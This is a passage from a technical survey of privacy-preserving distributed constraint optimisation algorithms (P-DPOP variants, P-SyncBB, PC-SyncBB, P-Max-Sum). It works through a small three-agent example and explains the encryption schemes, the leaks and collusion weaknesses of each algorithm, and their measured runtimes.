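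Léauté and Faltings fixed this for satisfaction problems, in which the tables count violated constraints. Ben's message to Ann would be 1 for her option 1 and 0 for her option 2. He adds a large random number to every entry above zero, so Ann might receive 48,212 and 0. She learns that option 1 doesn't work, but not how many constraints it would violate. This fix doesn't work for optimisation problems, because adding random numbers to some of the totals could change which is lowest.

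The decisions also leak information. Agents pass them down under codenames, but each agent still learns the values of its parent and of any other neighbours above it. In a satisfaction problem, an agent also learns which column of a disguised table contains the solution. The winning entry in that column must represent zero violations, so the agent can work out the offset and tell which other entries in the column are feasible.

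Faltings and colleagues think this level of privacy is enough for almost all applications. Airports have to know which airlines want their slots anyway, and everyone can see who flies where once the schedule starts. An airline mainly wants to keep its competitors from learning its constraints while the agents are still solving the problem. This argument works less well for scheduling meetings, where a person may care most about what the next person in the chain can infer.

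### Everyone takes a turn as root

Agents learn their parents' decisions in the downward phase, so P3/2-DPOP drops it. In each run, only the root learns its own value, so the agents repeat the whole computation with a different root until each has had a turn. After each run, the root adds a private constraint that fixes its variable to the chosen value. The agents use new codenames and offsets every time, so nobody can infer earlier decisions by comparing tables between runs.

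The order in which agents become root must also stay secret. Say the agents have the numbers 1 (Ann), 2 (Ben) and 3 (Cho). Each writes a list with a 0 at its own number and a 1 everywhere else:

- Ann: 0 1 1
- Ben: 1 0 1
- Cho: 1 1 0

They encrypt the lists with ElGamal, under a joint key that they can only use together. The lists then pass from agent to agent. Each agent shuffles the entries in a secret order of its own, the same for all three lists, and re-randomises them. Nobody knows the combined order. If it moves the third entry to the front, the lists become 1 0 1, 1 1 0 and 0 1 1. At the start of every run, each agent takes the next entry from its own list, and the group helps to decrypt it so that only that agent sees the result. Cho finds a 0 in the first run and becomes the root, Ann does so in the second and Ben in the third.

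All these messages pass only between neighbours. An agent forwards them by simple rules, such as "deliver this to the last agent below you", without learning where they end up.

For n variables, the re-rooting takes n(3n − 1)N encryptions and n²N joint decryptions, where N is the length of the lists. The lists are longer than n because the agents' anonymous numbering leaves gaps. With the settings that Léauté and Faltings used, N can be up to 21n, so ten agents need up to 60,900 encryptions and 21,000 joint decryptions. Every agent must take part in each decryption.

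P3/2-DPOP gives full decision privacy, but every agent can count the runs and so learn how many variables there are. This can help an agent work out that a neighbour is at the bottom of the tree and that the neighbour's table therefore contains only the neighbour's own costs. Léauté and Faltings conclude that P3/2-DPOP leaks constraint information in the same ways as P-DPOP but less often, because agents no longer learn the decisions they would need to recover an offset.

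For tables without offsets, re-rooting can reveal more private information. When Cho is the root of the original chain, Ben sends Cho the totals 6 and 5, and Cho can infer that the lowest Ann–Ben cost is exactly 2 when Ben picks 1. In P-DPOP with Ann as the root, Cho would receive only Ben's decision.

### Encrypted tables

P2-DPOP is older than P3/2-DPOP, which Léauté and Faltings built as a compromise between P2-DPOP and P-DPOP+. *Privacy-Preserving Multi-agent Constraint Satisfaction* (2009) introduced it because secure multiparty computation doesn't address how to keep agents' decisions private from one another. P2-DPOP uses the same re-rooting but replaces the offsets with ElGamal encryption, so an agent can't compare two entries in a table.

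The tables now contain only yes and no entries. An encrypted 1 means no, and an encryption of another agreed number, z, means yes. This is the reverse of Yokoo's scheme. Multiplying two encrypted entries gives a yes if either is a yes. To combine an encrypted entry with an unencrypted condition, an agent re-randomises the entry if the condition holds and replaces it with an encrypted no if it doesn't.

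Here is a run for the satisfaction version of the chain, where pairs may cost at most 3 and Ann is the root:

- Cho can find a partner value if Ben picks 1 but not if he picks 2, and sends him an encrypted yes and an encrypted no.
- If Ann picks 1, only Ben's 2 is compatible with her, and Cho's entry for that is no. Ben sends Ann an encrypted no for option 1, without being able to read it.
- If Ann picks 2, only Ben's 1 is compatible, and Cho's entry for that is yes. Ben sends an encrypted yes for option 2.
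- The group helps Ann decrypt her entries, and she picks 2.

If Ann has many options, she searches them by halves. She multiplies the entries for the first half together and asks the group to decrypt the product. If the result is a yes, she continues with that half, otherwise with the other. With eight options, this takes three or four joint decryptions rather than eight.

Léauté and Faltings list P2-DPOP's constraint privacy as full, and the protocol hides the tables from every agent on the way to the root. But the root learns slightly more than it should under the oracle test. The halving always ends at the first option that works, so Ann also learns that none of the earlier options do. Silaghi shuffled his problems to avoid this kind of leak. If all agents use the same z, the decrypted number is z raised to the number of ways to complete the solution, so the root can also count them. Raising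 each entry to a secret random power would hide the count and leave any entry of 1 unchanged.

ElGamal makes the tables larger because it can't check whether two encrypted entries are both yes. An agent with two children in the tree would need to do this, so the agents have to form a line in which each has only one agent directly below it. The line has a higher induced width than the tree, so the tables cover more variables. Each entry also takes 128 bytes with a 512-bit key, compared with 16 bytes for a 128-bit number. Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any computation on encrypted data, would remove the need for a line, but Léauté and Faltings doubted in 2013 that it was fast enough.

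This is how they rate the family, with the main extra costs compared to DPOP:

| Algorithm | Agent privacy | Topology privacy | Constraint privacy | Decision privacy | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPOP | full | partial | partial | partial | many short messages to elect the root |
| P-DPOP+ | full | partial, with fewer leaks | partial | partial | the same, plus larger tables |
| P3/2-DPOP | full | partial | partial | full | one run per variable, plus encryption for the re-rooting |
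| P2-DPOP | full | partial | full | full | the same, plus encrypted tables along a line |

Topology privacy is only partial throughout because agents can count codenames. An agent that sees two unknown codenames in a table may learn that the problem has more variables than it thought.

### How large a problem?

Léauté and Faltings ran these algorithms in the same tests as plain DPOP and Silaghi's protocol, again on a 2.2-GHz dual-core computer with 512-bit keys and a ten-minute limit. They used 128-bit offsets and reported medians over at least 100 random problems of each size. The times are estimates of how long the agents would have taken on separate machines, excluding network delays.

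The experiments used random graphs to be coloured with three colours, with one agent per node and an edge between 40 per cent of the pairs of nodes. Up to about ten nodes, P-DPOP was as fast as DPOP. On larger graphs it was one to two orders of magnitude slower, but its median time was still below 30 seconds at 22 nodes. P-DPOP+ couldn't solve graphs with more than 12 nodes. P3/2-DPOP took between 10 and 1,000 times as long as P-DPOP although its tables were about as large, so most of the extra time went into the encryption for the re-rooting. P2-DPOP+ timed out at ten nodes, and Silaghi's protocol at seven.

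The meeting problems had eight slots and two people per meeting. All participants came from a pool of only three agents, which made clashes more likely. P2-DPOP and Silaghi's protocol could each schedule four meetings within the time limit. P-DPOP was 10 to 100 times faster than both and only slightly slower than DPOP. With six meetings, P-DPOP+ took up to ten times as long as P-DPOP. Léauté and Faltings left out P3/2-DPOP because people at the same meeting learn each other's decision anyway.

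In graph colouring, P-DPOP handled 22 agents and P-DPOP+ handled at most 12, though later papers often give 12 as the limit of P-DPOP. They also often give 6 agents as its limit for meeting scheduling, but 6 is the number of meetings, all among the same three agents.

The third test was the allocation of eight airport slots to airlines that requested them in pairs, for take-off and landing. P2-DPOP solved problems with five requests, and Silaghi's protocol solved problems with four. P-DPOP's runtime hardly rose with the number of requests and was almost the same as DPOP's.

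The fourth was a game in which guests decide whether to go to a party, depending on which of their acquaintances will be there. The agents had to find a set of decisions that no guest would want to change alone. P2-DPOP solved only games with up to five guests, and Silaghi's protocol was at least ten times faster. In the DPOP versions, each guest keeps a copy of every acquaintance's variable, which makes the graph larger. Silaghi's protocol needs no copies and can hide the guests' decisions from their acquaintances. P-DPOP did far better than either, because the acquaintances formed a tree and DPOP's induced width stayed at 2 regardless of the number of guests.

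These times make the private algorithms look faster than they would be in practice. P-DPOP sent about ten times as many messages as DPOP in the meeting problems, mostly to elect the root, and each round of messages would add a delay on a real network. Keys of 512 bits are also too short to be safe today, and longer ones would slow down P3/2-DPOP and P2-DPOP.

All four tests were satisfaction problems. P-DPOP and P3/2-DPOP already minimise a sum, so they can handle costs without changes. P2-DPOP must replace each encrypted entry with a list of encrypted entries, an idea Yokoo and Suzuki had used for auctions. If entry k records whether the cost is at most k, multiplying two lists entry by entry gives the lower of the two costs, and shifting a list adds a known cost. The work grows in proportion to the highest cost the list must cover, so Ann, Ben and Cho would need about 15 times as many entries.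 In *Coordinating Logistics Operations with Privacy Guarantees*, Léauté and Faltings applied the approach to delivery companies that want to divide customers at the lowest total cost without revealing their own costs to each other.

None of these guarantees covers agents who pool what they know. Tassa, Grinshpoun and Yanai (2021), in *PC-SyncBB*, point out that the earlier private DCOP algorithms all assumed agents act alone. In the triangle, if Ann gives Ben the two offsets, he can read Cho's whole table.

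## Secure branch and bound, with and without collusion

DPOP's tables grow with the induced width, so it is impractical on dense constraint graphs, with or without privacy. Search algorithms keep their messages small but take more time. The simplest one for DCOPs is synchronous branch and bound (SynchBB), which Hirayama and Yokoo published in 1997. It leaked more than a central solver in the privacy experiments. Its secure versions use the spelling SyncBB.

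The agents pass a partial assignment and its running cost along a fixed order, here Ann, Ben, Cho. The bound is the lowest total cost found so far. Costs are never negative, so the agents can abandon a partial assignment as soon as its running cost reaches the bound. An agent that runs out of values hands the turn back to the previous agent.

| Ann | Ben | Running cost | Total if Cho picks 1 | Total if Cho picks 2 | Bound afterwards |
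|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | not tried | not tried | 5 |

The bound falls from 9 to 8, then 6, then 5. In the last row, the Ann–Ben cost alone exceeds the bound, so Ben drops the option and Cho never learns of it.

Each cut takes one comparison of the running cost with the bound, and agents in SyncBB send each other both values in the clear. Cho receives the running costs 5, 1 and 2, which are three of the four Ann–Ben costs, and can work out that the fourth is at least 5. Ann receives every new best solution and its total cost. By subtracting her own costs with Ben, she learns that the Ben–Cho costs are 4 and 3 if Ben picks 1. No solution cost less than 8 when she picked 1 and Ben picked 2, so the two Ben–Cho costs for Ben picking 2 must both be at least 7.

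### Keeping costs apart from choices

A total cost is much less useful to someone who doesn't know which choices produced it. *A Privacy-Preserving Algorithm for Distributed Constraint Optimization* (Grinshpoun and Tassa, 2014) built the P-SyncBB algorithm on this idea, and *P-SyncBB* (Grinshpoun and Tassa, 2016) made it faster and extended it to hide the final decisions. Only Ann, who is first in the order, knows the bound, and she never sees anyone else's value. The others see the values of everyone before them but no running costs.

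When Cho completes an assignment, Ann needs its total. Say it is Ann 2, Ben 1, Cho 2. Ben knows that his choice added 2, and Cho knows that the last choice added 3. All arithmetic is modulo a large number, here 1,000:

- Ben splits his 2 into 641 and 361, and gives 361 to Cho.
- Cho splits the 3 into 118 and 885, and gives 118 to Ben.
- Ben adds up what he holds, 641 + 118 = 759. Cho gets 361 + 885 = 1,246, or 246.
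- Ann receives 759 and 246, which add up to 1,005, or 5.

Each number on its own is random, so Ben and Cho learn nothing from the exchange and Ann learns only the total.

Ann must also tell everyone their final value without knowing it herself. After every complete assignment, each person encrypts their current value under their own Paillier key and sends it to her. She keeps the set from the best total so far and returns it at the end, after re-randomising each ciphertext so that Cho can't recognise it and work out when in the search Cho sent it. Ann asks for the values even when the total hasn't improved, because if she asked only after improvements, Cho could note Ann's and Ben's values each time and match them at the end with Cho's own final value.

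P-SyncBB does not provide agent privacy, because all the agents must know each other and their order. It does hide the constraint graph, because messages follow the agents' order rather than the graph. Two agents without a constraint between them also add a cost of 0, as they would if they had a constraint that happened to cost 0.

In a group of three, Ann can work out some of the choices behind the totals, although Grinshpoun and Tassa argue that she can't use the totals because she doesn't know those choices. Everyone after Ann tries their lowest-cost option first, and the last person tries only that one. Nobody among the first three cuts anything, so Ann receives four totals, 8 and 8 when she has 1, and 5 and 13 when she has 2. When she has 1, she knows from the table she shares with Ben that his lowest-cost option is 2, at a cost of 1. She can therefore infer from the first total that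 the lowest Ben–Cho cost is 8 − 1 = 7 if Ben picks 2, and from the second that it is 8 − 5 = 3 if he picks 1. With plain DPOP, she learned the 3 exactly but only that the other cost was at least 7. In larger groups she can infer less, because each total includes more costs that she doesn't know.

### Which number is larger?

P-SyncBB starts pruning with the fourth person in the order, so an example needs at least five people. Suppose that Dina comes fourth and someone else fifth. Ann has 2, Ben 1 and Cho 2, a total of 5, and Dina is considering an option that adds 4. That would bring the running cost to 9, above Ann's bound of 8, so Dina should drop the option. But she must not learn the 8 or the 5, and Ann must not learn the 9.

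Ben and Cho split their costs as before, but now Ben sends his 759 to Ann and Cho sends the 246 to Dina. Dina adds her own 4 to get 250. If she sent this to Ann, Ann could add 759 and recover the total, 9. Dina therefore adds a random mask, say 400, and sends Ann 650. Ann adds the 759, subtracts the bound, and gets 1,401.

This number equals Dina's mask, plus the difference between the running cost and the bound, plus 1,000 if the two shares wrapped around. If no total can exceed 50, Ann's number is either at most 50 above the mask or at least 950 above it. Here it is 1,001 above, so Dina learns from a first comparison that the shares wrapped around, and she raises her mask to 1,400. A second comparison checks whether Ann's number is at least as large as the new mask. Since 1,401 is more than 1,400, Dina drops the option.

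Both comparisons are cases of what Andrew Yao in 1982 called the millionaires' problem. Two people want to know which of them is richer without telling each other how much they have. General solutions need encryption that takes a lot of computation, so Grinshpoun and Tassa bring in a helper who is not supposed to learn the numbers either. They suggest Ben, the second person in the order.

For the first comparison, Ann sends Ben her 1,401, and Dina sends her mask plus a random number between 51 and 950, say 400 + 600 = 1,000. Ann's number is larger, which proves that the shares wrapped around. The two possible cases are too far apart for the random number to change the answer. In the second comparison, a difference of 1 can matter, so Ann and Dina agree on a secret random factor, say 3.7. Dina subtracts a random fraction, say 0.4, from her number so that Ben can't notice when the two numbers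 are equal. Ann and Dina then multiply their numbers by the factor. Ben receives 5,183.7 and 5,178.52 and reports that Ann's is larger.

The privacy proof treats the two comparisons separately, but if Ben helps with both, he can combine what he sees. He saw Ann's 1,401 in the first, so he can divide 5,183.7 by it to get the factor, 3.7. Dividing Dina's 5,178.52 by 3.7 gives 1,399.6, and since she subtracted less than 1, he knows that the running cost exceeds the bound by exactly 1. Asking Cho to help with the second comparison would prevent this.

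The masks also leak a little. If the sum of a mask and a running cost is very small or very large, Ann learns a bound on the running cost. With a modulus of 1,000 and totals up to 50, the chance of this is about 5 per cent per comparison, and it shrinks as the modulus grows. For 100 agents, costs up to 100 and 100 million comparisons, a modulus of about 2.5 × 10⁶⁹ keeps the probability of any such leak below 10⁻⁵⁰.

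The 2014 version used a slower comparison, in which the helper looked up a hashed number in a list that grew with the highest possible total. It also let the last agent see the whole solution. In that version, Grinshpoun and Tassa warned against publishing the final total. If Dina dropped an option that added 4, and the group later announced a best total of 7, she would know that the choices before hers added up to at least 3.

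### P-SyncBB against the DPOP family

Grinshpoun and Tassa ran their 2016 version on a laptop processor (Intel i7-4600U) and gave the program 8 GB of memory. They stopped a test if its 50 problems took more than 15 minutes each on average. They compared their version with P-DPOP+ and with an exhaustive search that had the same protections as P-SyncBB but did no pruning.

The density of a constraint graph is the fraction of agent pairs that have a constraint between them. At densities from 0.3 to 0.9, P-DPOP+ could solve random problems only up to six agents with six options each before it ran out of memory. In graph colouring with three colours, where two neighbours of the same colour incur a random private cost of up to 100, it could handle up to nine nodes but crashed on some of the densest graphs. It also slowed down as density rose, and on dense problems even the exhaustive search was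 faster. P-SyncBB was faster than the exhaustive search at every density, so its pruning saved more time than the required comparisons took.

The ranking was similar on other problems:

- On sparse random problems (density 0.3, six options), plain DPOP was faster than plain SyncBB, but P-DPOP+ scaled worse than even the exhaustive search.
- On networks with a few highly connected agents, which suit DPOP, P-SyncBB was still faster than P-DPOP+.
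- In meeting scheduling with eight slots and two people per meeting, drawn from a pool of three, P-SyncBB overtook even unprotected DPOP from five meetings on.

These results don't cover the original P-DPOP. In tests by Léauté and Faltings, it had coloured much larger graphs than P-DPOP+, so it would probably have been a closer rival on sparse graphs. P-DPOP also hides the agents from each other, which P-SyncBB can't do.

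To measure the overhead of privacy, Grinshpoun and Tassa compared P-SyncBB with plain SyncBB on larger problems, which were random problems with nine agents and nine options and graph-colouring problems with 16 nodes. P-SyncBB took a little over ten times as long. It sent about 30 times as many messages on the random problems and 60 to 70 times as many on the colouring problems. Density hardly changed these ratios.

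The running time of a search still reveals something about the constraints, as with Yokoo's servers. Grinshpoun and Tassa suggest that each agent could ignore a secret fraction of its cuts to make the running time less informative. Ignoring all the cuts would remove this leak, but the search would then be exhaustive.

### Two people pool what they know

P-SyncBB gives costs and choices to different people, so its privacy fails when those people talk to each other. In the five-person example, Ann holds the share 759 and Dina holds 246. Dina also received the choices Ann 2, Ben 1, Cho 2 in the clear, so together they know that these choices cost 5. Ann knows that her constraint with Ben accounts for 2 of the 5 and that she has none with Cho, so the Ben–Cho cost must be 3.

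Ann and Dina can repeat this for every combination. Since nobody before Dina cuts anything, she receives all eight joint choices of Ann, Ben and Cho, each with a new pair of shares. This gives Ann and Dina the complete Ben–Cho table, however many agents there are. If Ann colludes with someone further down the order, they learn the combined costs of everyone in between, which may not be enough to isolate one constraint.

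Grinshpoun and Tassa had noticed this weakness but left it for later work. Fixing it meant keeping the running cost split among all the agents, so all of them would have to take part in comparing it with the bound. Silaghi's protocols for exhaustive search already withstood a minority of colluders, but no private DCOP algorithm that prunes branches did.

### PC-SyncBB

Tassa, Grinshpoun and Yanai (2019), in *A Privacy Preserving Collusion Secure DCOP Algorithm*, presented a collusion-secure algorithm called PC-SyncBB, which Tassa and colleagues made faster in 2021. Nobody passes on a value, a running cost or a bound in readable form. Each person tells the next only that it is their turn. Each person also tries their options in a new, secret random order each time their turn comes, which stops Ann from guessing Ben's choice from his costs.

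Any two people who share a constraint split its current cost between them without telling each other their values. If Ann picks 2 from the options 1 and 2, she sends Ben the encrypted list 0, 1, with the 1 in the position of her value. Ben is trying option 1, which costs 5 if Ann has 1 and 2 if she has 2. He picks a random number, 20, and subtracts it from both costs modulo a prime, here 29, which gives 14 and 11. Paillier encryption lets him multiply the encrypted 0 by 14 and the encrypted 1 by 11 and add the results without decrypting anything. He sends the encrypted sum to Ann, who decrypts it and gets 11. Ben keeps the 20. Their numbers add up to 31, which is 2 modulo 29, the correct cost. Ann can't work out the cost from her 11 because she doesn't know Ben's random number, and Ben has seen only encrypted entries.

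Ben and Cho split the cost of Ben 1 and Cho 2 in the same way, into 7 for Ben and 25 for Cho. Ann now holds 11, Ben 20 + 7 = 27, and Cho 25. These add up to 63, which is 5 modulo 29. The bound is also held only as shares. When a complete assignment turns out to be better than the bound, each agent stores their current number as their new share of the bound and remembers their own value.

All the agents compare the two hidden totals through a joint protocol. Each agent splits its numbers into Shamir shares, which the agents can add without exchanging messages. The protocol is secure as long as fewer than half of the agents collude, so in a group of five Ann and Dina would learn nothing by pooling their numbers. The comparison uses a method by Nishide and Ohta. Testing whether a hidden number lies in the lower half of the range is easier than comparing two hidden numbers, so the agents run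 that test on the running cost, the bound, and the running cost minus the bound. If the running cost and the bound are in different halves, the first two tests give the answer. If they are in the same half, the running cost is smaller exactly when the difference wraps around into the upper half. For example, with a running cost of 5 and a bound of 6, the difference is −1, which is 28 modulo 29, so the running cost is smaller. The agents learn only the final answer, not the results of the three tests.

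The 2019 version instead used a garbled circuit, an encrypted program that the agents build together to make one comparison. Each program works only once, but the agents can build many of them before they know any of the inputs.

Tassa and colleagues describe two ways of handing the comparison to a smaller group. If at most c agents will ever collude, a committee of 2c + 1 agents is enough, and the agents draw a new one at random for each comparison. The agents can instead split their numbers among a fixed committee of outsiders. This protects each agent even if all the others collude, provided that most of the outsiders are honest.

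### What the cuts still reveal

Each comparison in PC-SyncBB reveals only whether the running cost is below the bound, but the agents make many comparisons on related numbers and can learn more by combining the results. Suppose that all three people try their options in the order of the table at the start of this section. When Ann picks 2, Ben's first option leads to two new best solutions, and his second fails before Cho gets a turn. Ann knows that Ben's options cost 2 and 6 with her. The one that failed must be the one that costs 6, because if he had tried it first, the bound would still have been at least 6 and the option that costs 2 would have passed. The best total is therefore at most 6, and the lowest Ben–Cho cost when Ben picks 1 is at most 4. From her own part of the solution alone, Ann could have inferred only that the hidden costs favour Ben's option 1 by at least 1, not how high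 they are.

Tassa and colleagues give an example in which the leak concerns the constraint graph. One of three agents has no constraints and wants to know whether the other two share one. If they don't, every total is 0 and the group announces a new best solution exactly once. If they do, and all the costs are different, there will usually be several announcements. Tassa and colleagues put the average at half the number of value pairs, which is too high. For costs in random order, it is about the natural logarithm of the number of pairs, or roughly five if the two agents have ten options each, so the first agent can still easily tell the two cases apart. The example is contrived, and Tassa and colleagues consider such leaks benign. To avoid them altogether, the agents would have to give up pruning.

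P-SyncBB has a similar leak that is easier to exploit. Each agent from the fifth on receives the values of the agents before it, but only for partial assignments that were not pruned. It can infer that any skipped combination costs at least as much as the last one it received.

Whether an algorithm like this has full constraint privacy depends on the standard. Goldklang and colleagues credit both P-SyncBB and PC-SyncBB with topology, constraint and decision privacy. By the oracle test, both have only partial constraint privacy, because agents learn things from the cuts that they could not infer from their own part of the solution. If one counts the values that agents try along the way, as Grinshpoun does, P-SyncBB also has only partial decision privacy, because it shows these values to everyone later in the order, whereas PC-SyncBB hides them.

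### Up to 19 agents

The comparison takes up most of PC-SyncBB's time. Tassa and colleagues timed it on Amazon servers on a local network, with one machine per agent, costs of up to 100 per constraint, and averages over 100 runs. The table gives milliseconds per comparison:

| Agents | Garbled circuit, including preparation | Garbled circuit, prepared in advance | Secret sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
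| 5 | 7.2 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 21.5 | 1.3 | 12.7 |
| 13 | 49.6 | 2.4 | 18.5 |
| 19 | 138.9 | 3.6 | 26.0 |

Secret sharing is faster overall. This surprised Tassa and colleagues because its circuit contains far more multiplications, but each one takes little computation, whereas every step of a garbled circuit requires encryption. Garbled circuits are faster if the agents can prepare them during idle time.

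At 26 milliseconds per comparison, half an hour is enough for about 69,000 comparisons. A colouring problem with 19 nodes and three colours has 1.16 billion joint assignments, and PC-SyncBB can solve it only because pruning removes nearly all of these assignments. This was the largest problem tested, at density 0.4. The limits were lower when agents had more options. The algorithm handled up to nine agents on random problems with six options and density 0.3, and up to 13 on networks with highly connected agents and five options. Tassa and colleagues conclude that it doesn't suit networks with highly connected agents.

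With seven agents and six options, the runtimes of SyncBB, P-SyncBB and PC-SyncBB changed only mildly between densities of 0.3 and 0.9. In the same test, each layer of protection made the search about 100 times slower, first from SyncBB to P-SyncBB and then from P-SyncBB to PC-SyncBB. In the 2016 experiments, the first layer slowed the search by a factor of only just over ten. Preparing the garbled circuits in advance reduces the slowdown from the second layer to a factor of about ten. PC-SyncBB also sent about 100 times as many messages as P-SyncBB.

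The volume of data jumps between 13 and 14 agents. With costs of up to 100, the highest possible total for 14 agents exceeds the 13-bit prime that Tassa and colleagues used for smaller groups, so they switched to a 31-bit prime. Smaller committees avoid the jump because fewer agents handle the numbers, and they also save time. With 19 agents, a version that withstands two colluders ran five to six times faster than the one that withstands nine, but it was still orders of magnitude slower than P-SyncBB.

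Tassa and colleagues therefore recommend P-SyncBB to groups that have no reason to suspect collusion. For larger problems they see more promise in incomplete algorithms, since a faster comparison doesn't change the exponential growth of the search.

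## Max-Sum under encryption and through outside mediators

Incomplete algorithms give up the guarantee of finding the optimum so that they can handle larger problems. Max-Sum, which Farinelli and colleagues introduced in 2008, is among the most studied. Its agents exchange tables of best totals, as in DPOP, but send them to all their neighbours instead of up a tree. Each table stays small because it covers the options of a single variable. The name comes from problems in which agents maximise rewards, but when the problem uses costs, they minimise instead.

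### Messages between variables and constraints

Max-Sum runs on a factor graph, which has one node for each variable and one for each constraint. For Ann, Ben and Cho, the graph is a line of five nodes: Ann, the Ann–Ben constraint, Ben, the Ben–Cho constraint and Cho. In each round, the two nodes on every edge send each other a message with one number for each option of that edge's variable.

A constraint with costs C tells a variable how cheap each option x could be, given the latest message Q from the variable on its other side:

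R(x) = the minimum over y of C(x, y) + Q(y).

A variable's Q message to a constraint is the sum of the latest R messages from all its other constraints. After a fixed number of rounds, each agent adds up the messages its variable has received and picks the option with the lowest sum.

In the first round every Q is zero. Ben receives (2, 1) from Ann's side, because the lowest Ann–Ben cost is 2 if he picks 1 and 1 if he picks 2. He receives (3, 7) from Cho's side. The sum is (5, 8), so he picks 1. Ann receives (1, 2) in the same round and would pick 1, the wrong choice. Ben then passes Cho's (3, 7) on to the Ann–Ben constraint, and in the third round Ann receives (8, 5) and switches to 2. Cho receives (6, 5) and also picks 2. The lowest sum for each of them is now 5, the cost of the optimal assignment.

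Max-Sum always works on a tree because every cost reaches each variable exactly once. *Privacy Preserving Implementation of the Max-Sum Algorithm and its Variants* (Tassa, Grinshpoun and Zivan, 2017) describes this case as running DPOP for all variables at the same time, with each variable as the root of its own run.

On a graph with cycles, messages travel round the cycles and the agents count costs more than once. With the extra Ann–Cho constraint from the section on DPOP, the true totals for Ann's two options are 8 and 6. After five rounds of Max-Sum she has 14 and 12, because each constraint has reached her from both directions. The 14 is less than twice 8 because it includes a message that has gone all the way round the triangle, which counts the Ann–Cho constraint as if Ann had picked 1 and the Ann–Ben constraint as if she had picked 2. Ann still makes the right choice, but in larger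 graphs such errors can change the choices, and the solutions often get better and worse from round to round without settling.

One of the two agents in a constraint has to run the constraint's node, and *Privacy Preserving Solution of DCOPs by Mediation* (Kogan, Tassa and Grinshpoun, 2023) shows how much that agent learns. If Ann runs the Ann–Ben node, she receives Ben's (3, 7), which are the lowest Ben–Cho costs. Under plain DPOP she learned only the 3 exactly. If Ben runs it, he sees that Ann's messages are always zero, so he knows she has no other neighbours and can work out her final sums and her choice.

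### Splitting every message in two

*Max-Sum Goes Private* (Tassa, Zivan and Grinshpoun, 2015) presented P-Max-Sum, the first private version of Max-Sum. The 2017 paper simplified it and tested it more thoroughly. The two agents who share a constraint run that constraint's node together. As in P-SyncBB, each agent holds one of two random shares of every number in the node's messages, and the two shares add up to that number modulo 1,000. For the (3, 7) from Cho's side, Ben might hold (412, 850) and Cho (591, 157).

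Next, Ben and Ann need shares of Ben's message to the Ann–Ben constraint, which is the same (3, 7). Ben can keep his shares, but Ann needs Cho's, and Ann and Cho are not supposed to learn that they have a neighbour in common. Each person therefore has a Paillier key pair whose private key is held by everyone except that person. Cho encrypts the shares with Ben's public key and sends them to Ben, who can't read them but passes them to Ann, who can. If Ben had more neighbours, he would add up their shares under encryption and send Ann one result, so she couldn't tell how many people had contributed. Ann has no other neighbours, so she makes up fresh shares of zero and goes through the same steps so that Ben can't tell.

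Finding a minimum is harder, because no one may see the totals. Take the cost of Ann's option 2, which is the lower of 2 + 3 and 6 + 7:

- Ben encrypts his shares, 412 and 850, with Ann's key and sends them to her.
- Without decrypting them, Ann adds her own shares (591 and 157), the Ann–Ben costs (2 and 6) and a random mask of 700. The encrypted results are 705 and 713.
- She shuffles them and sends them to Ben, who can decrypt them.
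- Ben takes the lower one, 705, picks a random 240 as his new share, and sends Ann the remaining 465.
- Ann subtracts her mask and gets 765. The two shares, 765 and 240, add up to 1,005, or 5.

With a mask of 990, Ben would have seen 995 and 3. The modulus is more than twice the highest possible total, so he can infer from a gap this wide that the 3 has wrapped around and that 995 stands for the lower number.

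After the last round, Ann's neighbours send her their shares of her final messages, encrypted with her key. She adds them to her own shares and a mask, shuffles the entries and asks one neighbour which entry is lowest. Only she can undo the shuffle, so only she learns her choice, which gives decision privacy. The agents get topology privacy by talking only to their neighbours and following the same steps however many neighbours an agent has. The shares and masks are for constraint privacy.

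Agent privacy fails because each agent's private key must be held by all the other agents, so they must all know one another. A trusted coordinator can fix this by acting once, at the start. Each agent tells the coordinator who its neighbours are, and the coordinator creates the keys and gives each private key only to the neighbours who need it. The coordinator never sees any costs, but it learns the whole constraint graph.

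### What the shuffle doesn't hide

When Ben sees 705 and 713, he learns that the two totals differ by 8. Tassa and colleagues accept this leak because the shuffle stops him from matching the totals to his options. But they warn that he can notice when the gaps stop changing, which suggests a graph with few or no cycles.

But Ben also knows the Ann–Ben costs, and he sees a pair of totals for each of Ann's options. Suppose Cho has a private cost of 2 for option 2, as in the DPOP example, so that Cho's side now costs 4 if Ben picks 1 and 7 if he picks 2. Ben then sees a gap of 1 for Ann's first option and 7 for her second. Both gaps fit only if Cho's side favours Ben's option 1 by 3. The Ben–Cho table alone would have given 4, so Ben knows that Cho has costs he can't see, which the shares were meant to prevent. Tassa and colleagues suggest comparing the totals two at a time, with a new mask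 for each pair, to hide convergence, but Ben would still see the gap within each pair. A garbled circuit would show him nothing, but they thought it impractical to run one for every entry of every message.

P-Max-Sum also assumes that nobody colludes. If another agent gives Ben the private key for his variable, he can read every message to and from it. Kogan and colleagues describe a second attack that needs no key. If Ann and Cho compare their messages, they find that Ben passed Ann exactly the numbers Cho had sent him, 591 and 157. They can infer that Ben has no other neighbours, because a third would have changed the numbers.

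### Runtime

The private version gives exactly the same solutions as plain Max-Sum, so the only cost is time. Tassa and colleagues measured up to 2 milliseconds for a Paillier encryption and 3 for a decryption, on a laptop processor (Intel i7-4600U) with 512-bit keys. From their operation counts, the delay for an agent with t neighbours, d options per variable and K rounds is at most about

K · t · d · (5d + 7) milliseconds.

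The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, so it matters only if it gives some agent more neighbours. In random graphs where agents had ten neighbours on average, the delay hardly changed between 100 and 1,000 agents, but it rose in networks with a few highly connected agents. The table applies the formula to similar settings. The last column is an estimate for longer keys, explained below.

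| Problem | Most neighbours | Options | Rounds | 512-bit keys | 2,048-bit keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 10 | 3 | 5 | 3 seconds | 3.5 minutes |
| Random, sparse | 10 | 5 | 50 | 80 seconds | 1.4 hours |
| Meetings | 10 | 20 | 10 | 3.6 minutes | 4 hours |
| Random, dense | 90 | 5 | 50 | 12 minutes | 13 hours |

In their own experiments, averaged over 100 problems per setting, colouring took less than a minute even with hundreds of agents. The other problems took between a couple of minutes and an hour, the longest with 25 options per variable. They also ran the whole algorithm in a simulator on a 24-core server, with 24 agents, a density of 0.2 and 50 rounds. It took 100 seconds with three options, 242 with five and 450 with seven. In 2015 they had estimated about 5 seconds for a typical meeting problem, but they had not counted repeating the minimisation for every option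 of the variable receiving the message, which makes a big difference with 20 time slots.

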